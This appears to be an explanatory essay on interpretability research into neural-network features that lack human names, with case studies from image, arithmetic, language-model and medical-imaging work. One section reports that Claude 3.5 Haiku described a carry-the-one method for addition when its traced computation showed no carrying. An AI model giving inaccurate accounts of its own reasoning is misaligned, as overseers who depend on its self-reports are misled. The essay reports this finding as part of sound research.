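# Do neural networks share human concepts? Features that have no human name

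## What would it mean for a network to use a concept that people do not have?

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. Its designers choose a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until the outputs are good. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished program follows. Interpretability researchers try to work out those rules by examining the numbers, and they mostly describe what they find in familiar terms, such as a part of the network that responds to dogs or to French text. But training only rewards good outputs, so a network doesn't have to divide up the world along lines that people already have words for, and researchers do find parts of networks that fit no description they have tried. Some of these parts may be useful concepts that people lack, while others may be artifacts of the tools used to study the network.

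### Activations, features and labels

A network processes an input in stages called layers. At each layer, it computes a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. This vector is called the activation for that input.

The obvious place to look for meaning is a neuron, a single position in the list. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the ideal case as a neuron whose value is large at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and which moves the output towards or away from blue things when a researcher changes it. Many neurons are instead polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents far more properties than it has neurons, so each property has to share neurons with others. Barez and colleagues still consider this a hypothesis, partly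 because polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with more than enough neurons.

A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers therefore look for directions rather than single neurons. The strength of a feature with direction φ in an activation h is roughly the projection φ·h, which is calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Suppose activations had only three entries and φ were (0.6, 0.8, 0). The feature would be strong in the activation (3, 4, 1), where the projection is 5, and absent in (4, −3, 1), where it is 0, even though the first neuron is more active in the second case. On the strongest version of this view, the whole activation is approximately a weighted sum of such directions, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, with weights that depend on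 the input. That is probably too strong, since language models represent weekdays and months, for example, as circles. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites this case in its survey of the shapes a representation can take.

Researchers do not agree on what "feature" means. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things they use the word for, from single neurons to the nodes of a circuit. Barez and colleagues at one point reserve it for representations of human-interpretable concepts, which would rule out features without a human name by definition. A broader definition leaves open whether such features exist.

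A direction has no label until a researcher gives it one. The researcher runs a lot of text through the network, collects the passages on which the feature is most active, and looks for what they have in common. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. One passage concerns "clashes between the Blues and Greens in Constantinople", another mentions the Eastern Roman Empire, a French one refers to "l'empire d'Orient", and a Spanish one refers to an eastern Roman emperor. The label "Byzantine Empire" is a good one because it covers all of these passages, although they are in different languages.

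There are far too many features to label by hand, so researchers use a language model, a practice known as automated labelling. The model compares passages where the feature's activity is high with passages where it is low, and writes a description of what distinguishes the first group. To score the description, a model marks further passages according to whether it applies, and the researcher checks how well the marks agree with the feature's real activity. A feature is named if a short description in existing words can predict its activity, and unnamed if nobody has found such a description, whatever the reason.

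The score matters because people read too much into top passages. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that interpreting directions from their top passages often yields plausible explanations even when the directions are chosen arbitrarily. They also describe a study of the language model BERT in which annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the passages came from.

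### Two ways to find a direction

One way to look for a concept in a network is to start from the concept and search for it with a probe. For example, researchers can record the network's activations for photographs with and without stripes, then train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart from the activations alone. If the classifier is linear, its weights give a candidate direction for "striped". The method takes little compute, but it needs labelled examples, so it can only find concepts that somebody already had in mind. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present. As Sharkey and colleagues stress, the network may not use it.

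The other is to let a second network propose the directions. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation h, converts it into a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds h from the few entries that remain. A common training objective is to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute sizes of the entries of z, and λ sets how heavily the training penalises using many entries at once. Each entry, or latent, has its own direction, and together these directions form a dictionary. The hope is that each latent corresponds to one thing. Early dictionaries, Peng and colleagues recall, included latents for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers. Nobody has to supply a list of concepts beforehand, which is why most unnamed features come to light this way. The dictionary does depend on its training data, though. Sharkey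 and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on general pretraining text mostly lack a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted data have one.

### Two overlapping circles

A concept is a reusable unit of knowledge that sorts cases and helps with a task. Unlike a feature, which belongs to a particular network, a concept can be held by a person or a network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) give the example of a beak. Someone who knows what a beak is can use that knowledge to identify birds and can teach it to someone else. They use teachability as a test, counting a candidate as a concept if another agent can learn it and then do better at a task. A concept doesn't need a name to pass this test, and Barez and colleagues state that concepts "need not admit a natural human description".

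AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) describes a keynote in which Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, pictured two overlapping circles. One, H, holds what people can represent, and the other, M, holds what machines can represent. Some concepts belong only to people (H − M) and others only to machines (M − H). Kim's example from the machine-only region is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators found the move very strange, and it changed the course of the game. In a later talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) allowed that players can perhaps explain the move in retrospect, in pages of detail, but said that they do not know how to generalise it. This distinction is useful because a person who can explain one case but cannot recognise the next does not yet have the concept.

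The circles illustrate a question but don't measure anything. They also don't specify whose concepts belong in H. Kim introduces them with two people from different cultures, and a few specialists could easily know a concept that most people lack. Pierucci and colleagues draw H entirely inside M. Their M is everything that one particular model represents and uses, and their H is the part of it that people can interpret, so human concepts that the model lacks do not appear. The two drawings are compatible, but H stands for different things in them.

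Even when a network's concept and a person's go by the same name, their boundaries can differ. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, give the example of the "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracks reasonably well whether a text is positive or negative. They would rather call its concept "sentiment" with a subscript M for machine, because it probably sorts some texts in ways no person would. They expect the same of most concepts that people and networks seem to share.

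For sentiment, this is expected rather than measured. Image models provide firmer examples. Sharkey and colleagues cite models that recognise elephants more by their hide than by their shape, and models that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Such a model would label many of the same photographs "fish" as a person would, but would presumably do badly on a fish in open water. A label can score highly despite this kind of difference. If a neuron agrees with a human reader on 900 film reviews out of 1,000, the other 100 could be noise, or they could show where the neuron's concept differs from the reader's. A second human reader provides a fair baseline, since people also disagree about sentiment. Disagreement is unsurprising on reviews that both readers find hard, but a cluster of disagreements on reviews that both find easy suggests that the neuron tracks something else.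 *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a feature should not only be active on the right inputs but also play the same role in the network's computation that the concept plays for people.

### Four things that "no human name" can mean

Sometimes people have a concept but no single word for it. Russian has separate words for lighter blue (*goluboy*) and darker blue (*siniy*). English speakers use phrases instead, but they can see the difference. Hewitt and colleagues mention the exact placement of the chairs at a table in relation to one person, a concept that no language is likely to name because hardly anyone would use the word. A network's features can also combine familiar concepts in ways that have no single word but can be fully described in a phrase. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate this with a latent for words that begin with "e",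 except "elephant".

Other concepts have no word and are hard to capture in a phrase, but people can learn them from examples. The Korean word *jeong* is like this for someone who speaks no Korean. Kim describes it as more than liking and less than love, never romantic and never sudden, and adds that an outsider would have to learn a lot about Korean culture to truly understand it. The description gives the listener a rough idea, and the rest has to come from experience. A teachable concept is like this but has no name in any language, and Hewitt and colleagues propose coining words for such concepts. They concede that a long enough description might exist for any concept, so the difference between a compound and a teachable concept is one of degree. The practical test is whether the phrase alone lets a newcomer sort new cases.

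The most radical possibility is that a network uses a concept people could not learn. Pierucci and colleagues use the term "xeno-representations" for distinctions that a model uses and that have no adequate human counterpart. They imagine a feature that is active on a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule is read, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "Violated expectation" roughly describes all four, but the model might be using a more exact distinction.

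Pierucci and colleagues support this possibility with a counting argument. They count every way of splitting a network's possible internal states into two groups as a possible distinction. If there are infinitely many states, there are uncountably many splits, but any language has only countably many finite descriptions, so some splits have no description. A real network has a finite number of states, N, and therefore 2^N splits, most of which would need impossibly long descriptions. The argument is sound but settles very little because, as they acknowledge, nearly all of these splits are arbitrary and no network uses them. The same count would apply to the states of a human brain. Whether any trained model relies on a distinction that people cannot grasp is an empirical question.

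Finally, the feature may be an artefact of the measuring tool. In that case, the autoencoder has produced a direction that has no sensible label and that the network does not use.

Three tests help to separate these cases.

| What "no human name" means | Recurs, and changes the output when altered | A longer phrase predicts new cases | People can learn it from examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
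| Compound | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Teachable concept | Yes | No | Yes |
| Concept beyond people | Yes | No | No |
| Artefact of the tool | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |

Researchers should first rule out artefacts. Pierucci and colleagues want a candidate to recur across prompts and datasets and to have specific effects when researchers strengthen or suppress it. Those effects must be distinguishable from the effects of matched random directions, since a large enough push in any direction will disturb a network. Researchers can also retrain the autoencoder from a different random start and check whether the candidate reappears. Barez and colleagues list instability across such restarts among the method's known failings. An artefact can still have a clear description. The "elephant" exception does, but it probably comes from the autoencoder, because a separate latent for "elephant" already covers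 that word and leaving the general latent off saves an active entry.

The phrase test is the scoring step of automated labelling, with longer descriptions allowed. In the teaching test, people sort some cases, study examples, and then sort cases they have not seen, ideally alongside a group that gets the same practice with unrelated examples. Failure on either test is much less informative than success, because a better phrase or a better lesson might have worked. Kim reports that, in a study of the chess program AlphaZero, there were some concepts that none of the experts learned. Those concepts may be beyond people, but the study cannot establish that, because it tested only a few experts with limited time and a handful of positions.

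## What do features without a human name look like?

Most of the unnamed features that researchers have analyzed are easier to understand than those chess concepts. Once researchers worked out what these features compute, they could describe them in a sentence or a formula. Image recognition has some harder cases, where networks rely on patterns that people can barely see or can't see at all.

### Fine detail on one side, coarse detail on the other

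The early layers of an image network contain neurons for edges and curves, which was not very surprising because animal brains have similar cells. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) describe an unexpected kind of neuron in the early layers of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Fifteen neurons in one layer are active when one side of a small patch of the image is full of fine detail and the other side is smooth or blurred. In image processing terms, the detailed side has a high spatial frequency and the smooth side a low one.

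The researchers checked this description in three ways. First, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to make a neuron as active as possible, which produced images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. Second, they collected the photographs that activate the neurons most. Many showed a sharp object against a blurred background, such as the head feathers of a hummingbird, but others showed brushed metal next to a shiny screen or the text of a watermark, so the neurons can activate without an object's edge. Third, they drew artificial patterns and varied the angle of the dividing line and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded most strongly to a limited range of angles, and together the neurons covered all angles. This last check is the most convincing, because it tests the description on images that nobody chose for activating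 the neurons strongly.

The connections show how the detectors work. All the detectors take input from the same two groups of neurons in the previous layer, one that responds to fine texture and one to coarse texture. A detector for "fine on the left, coarse on the right" has positive connections from the fine group on the left and negative ones on the right. Its connections from the coarse group have the opposite signs. In the next layer, eight of the twenty neurons with the strongest connections to the detectors help to find boundaries. The detectors would help with this in photographs, where the camera often keeps the subject sharp and blurs the background. The evidence that the network uses the detectors comes from these connections, not from an experiment that switches the detectors off.

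Schubert and colleagues found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always about 30% of the way through the network, so the detectors are not a quirk of one training run. They are a clear example of a compound. No language seems to have a word for what they detect, although photographers call the look of an out-of-focus area *bokeh*. Given the phrase "fine detail on one side, coarse detail on the other", a newcomer can sort new images.

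Mice seem to have something similar. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, showed mice 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of neurons in the first visual area of the cortex. Overnight they trained a network to predict each neuron's response. They used this network to design twenty images for each neuron, as different from one another as possible but all predicted to excite it strongly. When they showed the mice these images, the neurons responded about 75% as strongly as they did to their single best image, not far from the predicted 85%.

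For many neurons, all twenty images shared a fixed pattern in one part of the neuron's field of view, while the other part showed different crops of the same texture. The University of Göttingen, where some of the researchers work, compares the fixed part to the mouth and nose on a face, which must be arranged correctly, and the texture part to a bird's plumage. About 77% of the neurons preferred finer detail in the texture part than in the fixed part. Ding and colleagues ran the same procedure on simulated versions of the classic textbook cell types and did not find this preference, so the procedure probably did not create it.

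Ding and colleagues write that this closely parallels the high-low frequency detectors. They also replaced the birds and backgrounds in photographs with striped patterns, and 99% of the neurons preferred an image that contained a boundary. For 39%, only the fineness of the stripes changed at the preferred boundary. I would put less weight on this last result if it stood alone, because it comes from the predictive network rather than live mice, and that network is of the same general type as InceptionV1. The match is also loose, since the artificial detectors compare two frequencies, while the two halves of a mouse cell's receptive field also differ in how much shifting they tolerate.

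### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition is the arithmetic of clocks. Eight hours after seven o'clock is three o'clock, because 7 + 8 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to add numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs, and it had to work out the rest.

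The network receives each number as a list of 113 entries, with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, rather than as a quantity. *Short Remark on the (subjective) mathematical ‘naturalness’ of the Nanda—Lieberum addition modulo* emphasizes this detail, which casual readers could miss. Nothing in the encoding indicates that 8 comes after 7, and there are no digits to carry. The network has to learn from examples that the numbers form a circle.

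Nanda and colleagues noticed that activity throughout the network rises and falls in regular waves as an input number increases. They applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves of different frequencies, and found that the network relies on only five: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each frequency, the network turns the number a into a point on a circle,

(cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p))

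where p is the modulus. It does the same for b, then combines the two points using the school identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

which give the point for a + b. Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score:

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Here αₖ is the weight of each frequency. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so every term peaks at the correct answer.

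For 7 + 8 modulo 12 with k = 1, each hour is 30°. The number 7 sits at 210° and 8 at 240°. Their cosines are −0.87 and −0.5, and their sines are −0.5 and −0.87. The identities give a cosine of 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and a sine of 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, which is the point at 90°, or three o'clock. The score for c = 3 is cos(360°) = 1. But the score for c = 4 is cos(330°) = 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. More frequencies widen the gap, as this calculation with k = 1, 3 and 5 and equal weights shows:

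| Candidate answer c | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 or 7 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 10 or 8 | −0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

The frequency k = 3 does not distinguish 3 from 7 or 11 by itself, but the other two frequencies rule out 7 and 11. With a modulus of 113, the cancellation is less tidy, but the principle is the same.

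The evidence that the network works this way is unusually good. The formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores makes the network's predictions much worse, while removing everything except the five makes them slightly better. In 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency accounts for more than 85% of the variance. During training, the network first memorises its training pairs, then gradually builds the circular method, and only starts to get new pairs right when it sheds the memorised answers. Its test accuracy therefore gave no sign of the features until long after they began to form.

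A neuron whose activity follows a wave of frequency 42 has no everyday name, but the wave's formula predicts that activity for any pair of numbers. If mathematical notation counts as human language, the feature is a compound of concepts that are several centuries old, and anyone who can read a clock knows their simplest version.

Researchers have disagreed about what to call the whole method. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) review the dispute in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. Nanda's network uses a "clock", which adds the angles. Other networks use a "pizza", which takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. For 7 and 8, the midpoint lies in the direction of half past seven, and all pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre. A single network can use both methods.

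McCracken and colleagues argue that these are two versions of a single algorithm, related to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets you identify a number from its remainders. For example, the answer to 7 + 8 modulo 12 leaves remainder 0 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4, and 3 is the only number below 12 that does both. A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to use, but a neuron can still respond to an approximate group of answers, those near the peaks of its wave. Several such groups overlap only at the right answer. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the trained networks they examined fit this. So three names for the method can all be accurate, at different levels of detail.

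The circle also appears reliably when networks start from random values. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes this to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some frequencies happen to start with an advantage. Larger models trained on ordinary text have related features. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, three mid-sized language models place numbers on a helix, a circle stretched into a coil, and add them with a version of the clock method.

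### Claude's arithmetic, and its account of it

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, works out 36 + 59. They built a more readable stand-in for parts of the model, with 30 million features in place of its neurons, and traced which features influenced which others. To find out what an addition feature does, they measured its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the results as a square. A feature for a certain approximate total appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for the last digits as a regular grid of points.

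Claude adds 36 and 59 using two calculations that run in parallel. The first estimates the sum, with features for "something near 36 plus something near 60" activating a feature for "the sum is near 92". The second finds the exact last digit, with a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activating one for "the sum ends in 5". Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

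When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They traced this longer conversation and found the same features as before, with no sign of carrying. They attribute this to Claude having learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and to do sums through a separate process that nobody wrote down. A model's own account is therefore a poor source of names for its features, at least for arithmetic.

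The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active in text that doesn't look like addition. In one example, a table of astronomical observations, a measurement starts at minute 6 and the earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so it should end around minute 45. Another example is a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

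This is again a short compound, but without the plot of 10,000 sums, someone who saw only the citation and the table might well have labelled the feature "numbers in technical documents" or given up on it. Arithmetic is a favourable case because a researcher can list all the relevant inputs. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

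### Counting characters without seeing the page

Much of the text that language models learn from has lines of a fixed width. To predict where a line will break, a model has to track how many characters the line already contains, but it receives text as chunks with no character counts attached. People can see when they are running out of room. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks.

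Ten features track the position in the line. One is active from roughly 35 to 55 characters after the last line break, the next from about 45 to 65, and so on, with wider ranges further along the line. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strength gives a more precise position. Together, the ten features trace a single twisting curve in activation space, and this curve fits almost entirely into six dimensions. Other features track the width of earlier lines in the same way.

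The model compares the character count with the line width by rotating one curve against the other. Certain attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier in the text, line up each character count with a slightly larger line width, so they respond strongly when the current line is almost full. Several heads do this with different offsets, which gives a finer estimate of the space left. The model then combines this estimate with the length of the next word. In one test passage, lines are up to 50 characters wide and the current line has 42, which leaves eight. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters including the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model breaks the line.

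Two kinds of experiment support this account. When Gurnee and colleagues erased the six dimensions, the model's predictions became much worse where a line break came next but hardly changed elsewhere. When they substituted the average activation for a different character count, the model moved its line break accordingly. They also produced an equivalent of an optical illusion by inserting the characters @@, which mark positions in records of code changes, into ordinary prose. This interfered with some of the counting heads and disrupted the line break.

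These features are also compounds, since "between 35 and 55 characters since the last line break" is a good description of one, but they were hard to name. The researchers began with probes and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. Unsupervised features then helped them make progress, but dozens seemed to be vaguely about line breaks, and reading the top passages did not show how they differed. The differences became clear only when the researchers wrapped the same prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and measured each feature at each position. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports that automated labels, too, often miss what counting features do in other models.

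A person might prefer to name the whole curve "position in the line" and treat the ten features as marks on a ruler. Dictionaries of different sizes place these marks in similar positions, so they are not arbitrary, but some split further according to the width of the line. Naming each feature separately gives an accurate description, but a much longer one than necessary.

### Patterns that work for networks and look like noise to people

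An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually so slightly that people hardly notice, to make a network give the wrong answer. Changing a few pixel values can switch the network's label for an image from "dog" to "cat". In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that these alterations exploit patterns that help to classify images correctly but that people don't use.

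Their definitions are simplest for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is a function f that turns an image x into a number. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average, meaning that the expected value of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if this remains true after an adversary makes the worst small change δ to each image, meaning that the expected value of the minimum of y·f(x + δ) over the allowed changes is still positive. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images but no longer agrees with the label on average after such changes.

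In the main experiment, a photograph of a dog is altered slightly until an ordinary trained network classifies it as a cat, and the altered photograph is then labeled "cat". The whole training set is treated this way, so nearly every image looks mislabeled to a person. A new network is trained from scratch on these images alone, then tested on normal photographs with correct labels. If the alterations were meaningless, the new network should do no better than guessing.

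| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards the next class in a fixed order | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. If every altered dog carries the label "cat", a network that learned from the visible dogs would call real dogs cats and get them wrong. The network in the last row scored 43.7%, so it must have relied on the faint patterns that the alterations added.

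The journal *Distill* published several responses that year. Gabriel Goh, in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that the random version of the experiment leaks some robust information, which accounts for part of its accuracy, but that the fixed-order version does not. Preetum Nakkiran, in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but from which a new network learns nothing about the real classes. So adversarial examples can exploit either useful patterns or flaws in a particular network. Eric Wallace, in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, pointed out that a network can also learn from another network's ordinary mistakes, because those mistakes carry information about what the first network learned. On this reading, the experiment is one example of a more general way to copy knowledge between networks.

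In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) accepts that the patterns can be predictive and asks what they are patterns of. They might be properties that the objects really have but people can't see. They might also be artefacts of how a network processes an image, much as lens flare is an artefact of how light passes through a camera. A viewer who understands flare can use it to work out where the sun is, even though it isn't part of the scene. Such an artefact differs from a spurious entry in an autoencoder's dictionary because the network uses it. Whether anyone should trust it depends on whether it would persist with a different camera, dataset or network.

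Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested non-robust features on networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of an image. The features were far less useful there than for ordinary classifiers, which suggests that they are partly shortcuts specific to one style of training. People are also somewhat sensitive to adversarial changes. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. Their choices matched the direction of the alteration more often than chance, even when the changes were very small.

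A second network can learn non-robust features from examples, but no experiment has shown that people can learn to classify photographs by them. They are therefore the most plausible candidates here for concepts that people can't learn. However, people are weakly sensitive to these features, and the features transfer poorly to other kinds of training. Both findings count against the stronger claim that they are such concepts.

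### Sex and race in medical images

Networks can detect features in medical images that specialists did not know were there. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, trained a network on photographs of the back of the eye. It predicted the patient's sex, which eye doctors had no known way to tell from these photographs, with an area under the curve of 0.97. This means that, given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, the network correctly identifies which is which about 97% of the time.

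Researchers first tried to locate the cue within the eye. Heat maps from Poplin's network highlighted the optic disc, the blood vessels and the macula, the area responsible for sharp central vision. Those are most of what an eye photograph shows. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) found that accuracy fell from 85.4% in healthy eyes to 69.4% in eyes with disease at the fovea, the centre of the macula. *Interpretable gender classification from retinal fundus images using BagNets* (Ilanchezian, Kobak and colleagues, 2021) used a network that classifies small patches separately and then averages the results. It did about as well as a standard network, so the cue does not depend on the overall layout of the eye. Patches from the optic disc mostly counted towards "male" and patches from the macula towards "female".

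In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) went beyond locating the clues a network uses and described them as measurable differences. Ophthalmologists who had been guessing at chance level improved clearly after they were taught these differences. At least part of what the network uses is therefore a combination or a teachable concept that nobody had thought to look for.

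It has been harder to explain how networks identify a patient's recorded race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict the race that patients had reported. On X-rays, the networks reached areas under the curve of 0.91 to 0.99, where guessing would give 0.5. Radiologists cannot do this. The researchers tested the obvious explanations one at a time. Body mass index alone gave 0.55, and the pattern of diseases gave 0.61. Reducing the information about bone density made little difference. The networks still performed well on images filtered so heavily that people could no longer recognise them as X-rays. No single region of the body or band of detail accounted for the result.

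Some of the cue may come from how the X-ray was taken and processed rather than from the patient's body. William Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias*, found that the way hospitals take and process X-rays affects these predictions. If patients from different groups tend to have their X-rays taken with different equipment or settings, a network can pick up the difference. A phrase about exposure or image processing would then describe that part of the cue. The rest remains unexplained. Nobody has yet isolated the feature behind it inside the network, and high accuracy alone can't show which kind of unnamed feature it is.

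## When a feature cannot be labelled, is the network strange or the tool poor?

A failed label is weak evidence that a network has an unfamiliar concept, because labels also fail for ordinary reasons. The unit may have several unrelated functions, or it may be a latent that the autoencoder produced and the network doesn't use. The labeller may have seen too few passages, or only the text before each activation even though the feature concerns the next word. These explanations imply different results, so researchers can test them separately.

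| Why the label failed | How to check |
| --- | --- |
| The unit has several unrelated jobs | Group its activations by what caused them and how they affected the output, then see whether the groups have anything in common |
| The latent is an artefact of the autoencoder | Erase its direction from the activations and retrain, since an artefact of training should come back anyway |
| The labeller saw too few examples | Score the label on weak activations and near misses as well as on the top passages |
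| The labeller saw only earlier text | Show it the words that follow, and the words that the feature makes more likely |
| People lack the concept | Rule out the other explanations, then see whether people can learn from examples to predict the feature |

A neuron that represents one concept humans lack is especially hard to tell apart from a neuron that represents several unrelated concepts. Someone who had never heard of mammals might examine a neuron that responds to whales, bats and mice, and conclude that it represents three separate things. Looking at what the network does next would help. If the network predicts the same things for all three animals, such as milk, the neuron probably represents one concept.

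### Good labels from networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it didn't correct for making so many comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI researchers have a similar problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal experiments can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

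For autoencoders, the main evidence comes from Heap, Lawson and colleagues' *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They took several Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers. They then trained autoencoders on both versions and scored automated labels for 100 latents from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the labels for the random network scored about as well as those for the trained one.

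A random network turns the same word into the same numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find a direction for that word. The label "the word *serendipitous*" would be accurate, but it would describe the input rather than anything the network had learned. The latents fit this explanation, because in the random networks they tended to be active on only one word or a few, even in late layers. In the trained networks, they covered a wider range of words from layer to layer.

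Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which they kept the trained weights but fed in fresh random numbers for every word, so that a repeated word looked different each time. The labels then did little better than guessing. These latents had no usable label because there was nothing consistent to describe. They were also active on a wide range of words, as a latent for an abstract idea would be, so we can't use a scattered pattern of activity to tell an abstract feature from noise.

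Labels still have some value. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on chess, in which autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Chess may be a better test because the input contains no ready-made word for a useful concept such as a knight fork. A label that names a single word is therefore poor evidence of a learned concept, but a label like "Byzantine Empire", which covers passages in several languages with few words in common, is much better.

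### Latents that are active much of the time

Autoencoder training pushes latents to be active rarely, but some are active on 10% to 50% of words. These "dense" latents are hard to label from the passages that activate them, and researchers have suspected that they are a by-product of the autoencoder's training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. The researchers erased the directions of the dense latents from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. The new autoencoder learned almost no dense latents. When they instead erased the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new autoencoder still learned dense ones, so something in the model's own activations must produce them.

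Many of the dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's strength can't fall below zero, so the autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. A labeller who looks at each latent separately could easily miss that both represent the same quantity.

Sun and colleagues found functions for many of these latents by comparing them with properties other than the text's topic. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Others make the model more or less likely to produce words that begin with a certain letter. For one latent, 98 of the 100 most affected tokens (words or pieces of words) begin with R. One pair closely tracks how uncertain the model is about the next word, and erasing it makes the model's predictions more confident. The passages that activate this pair most strongly would be a poor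 guide to its function, because a model can be uncertain in almost any text.

Another group of latents comes closer to being impossible to label. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues strengthened one latent of a pair at a time and asked a language model to judge which side the resulting text resembled. For the eleven pairs that worked best, the judge was unsure in 2% to 5% of cases when its examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

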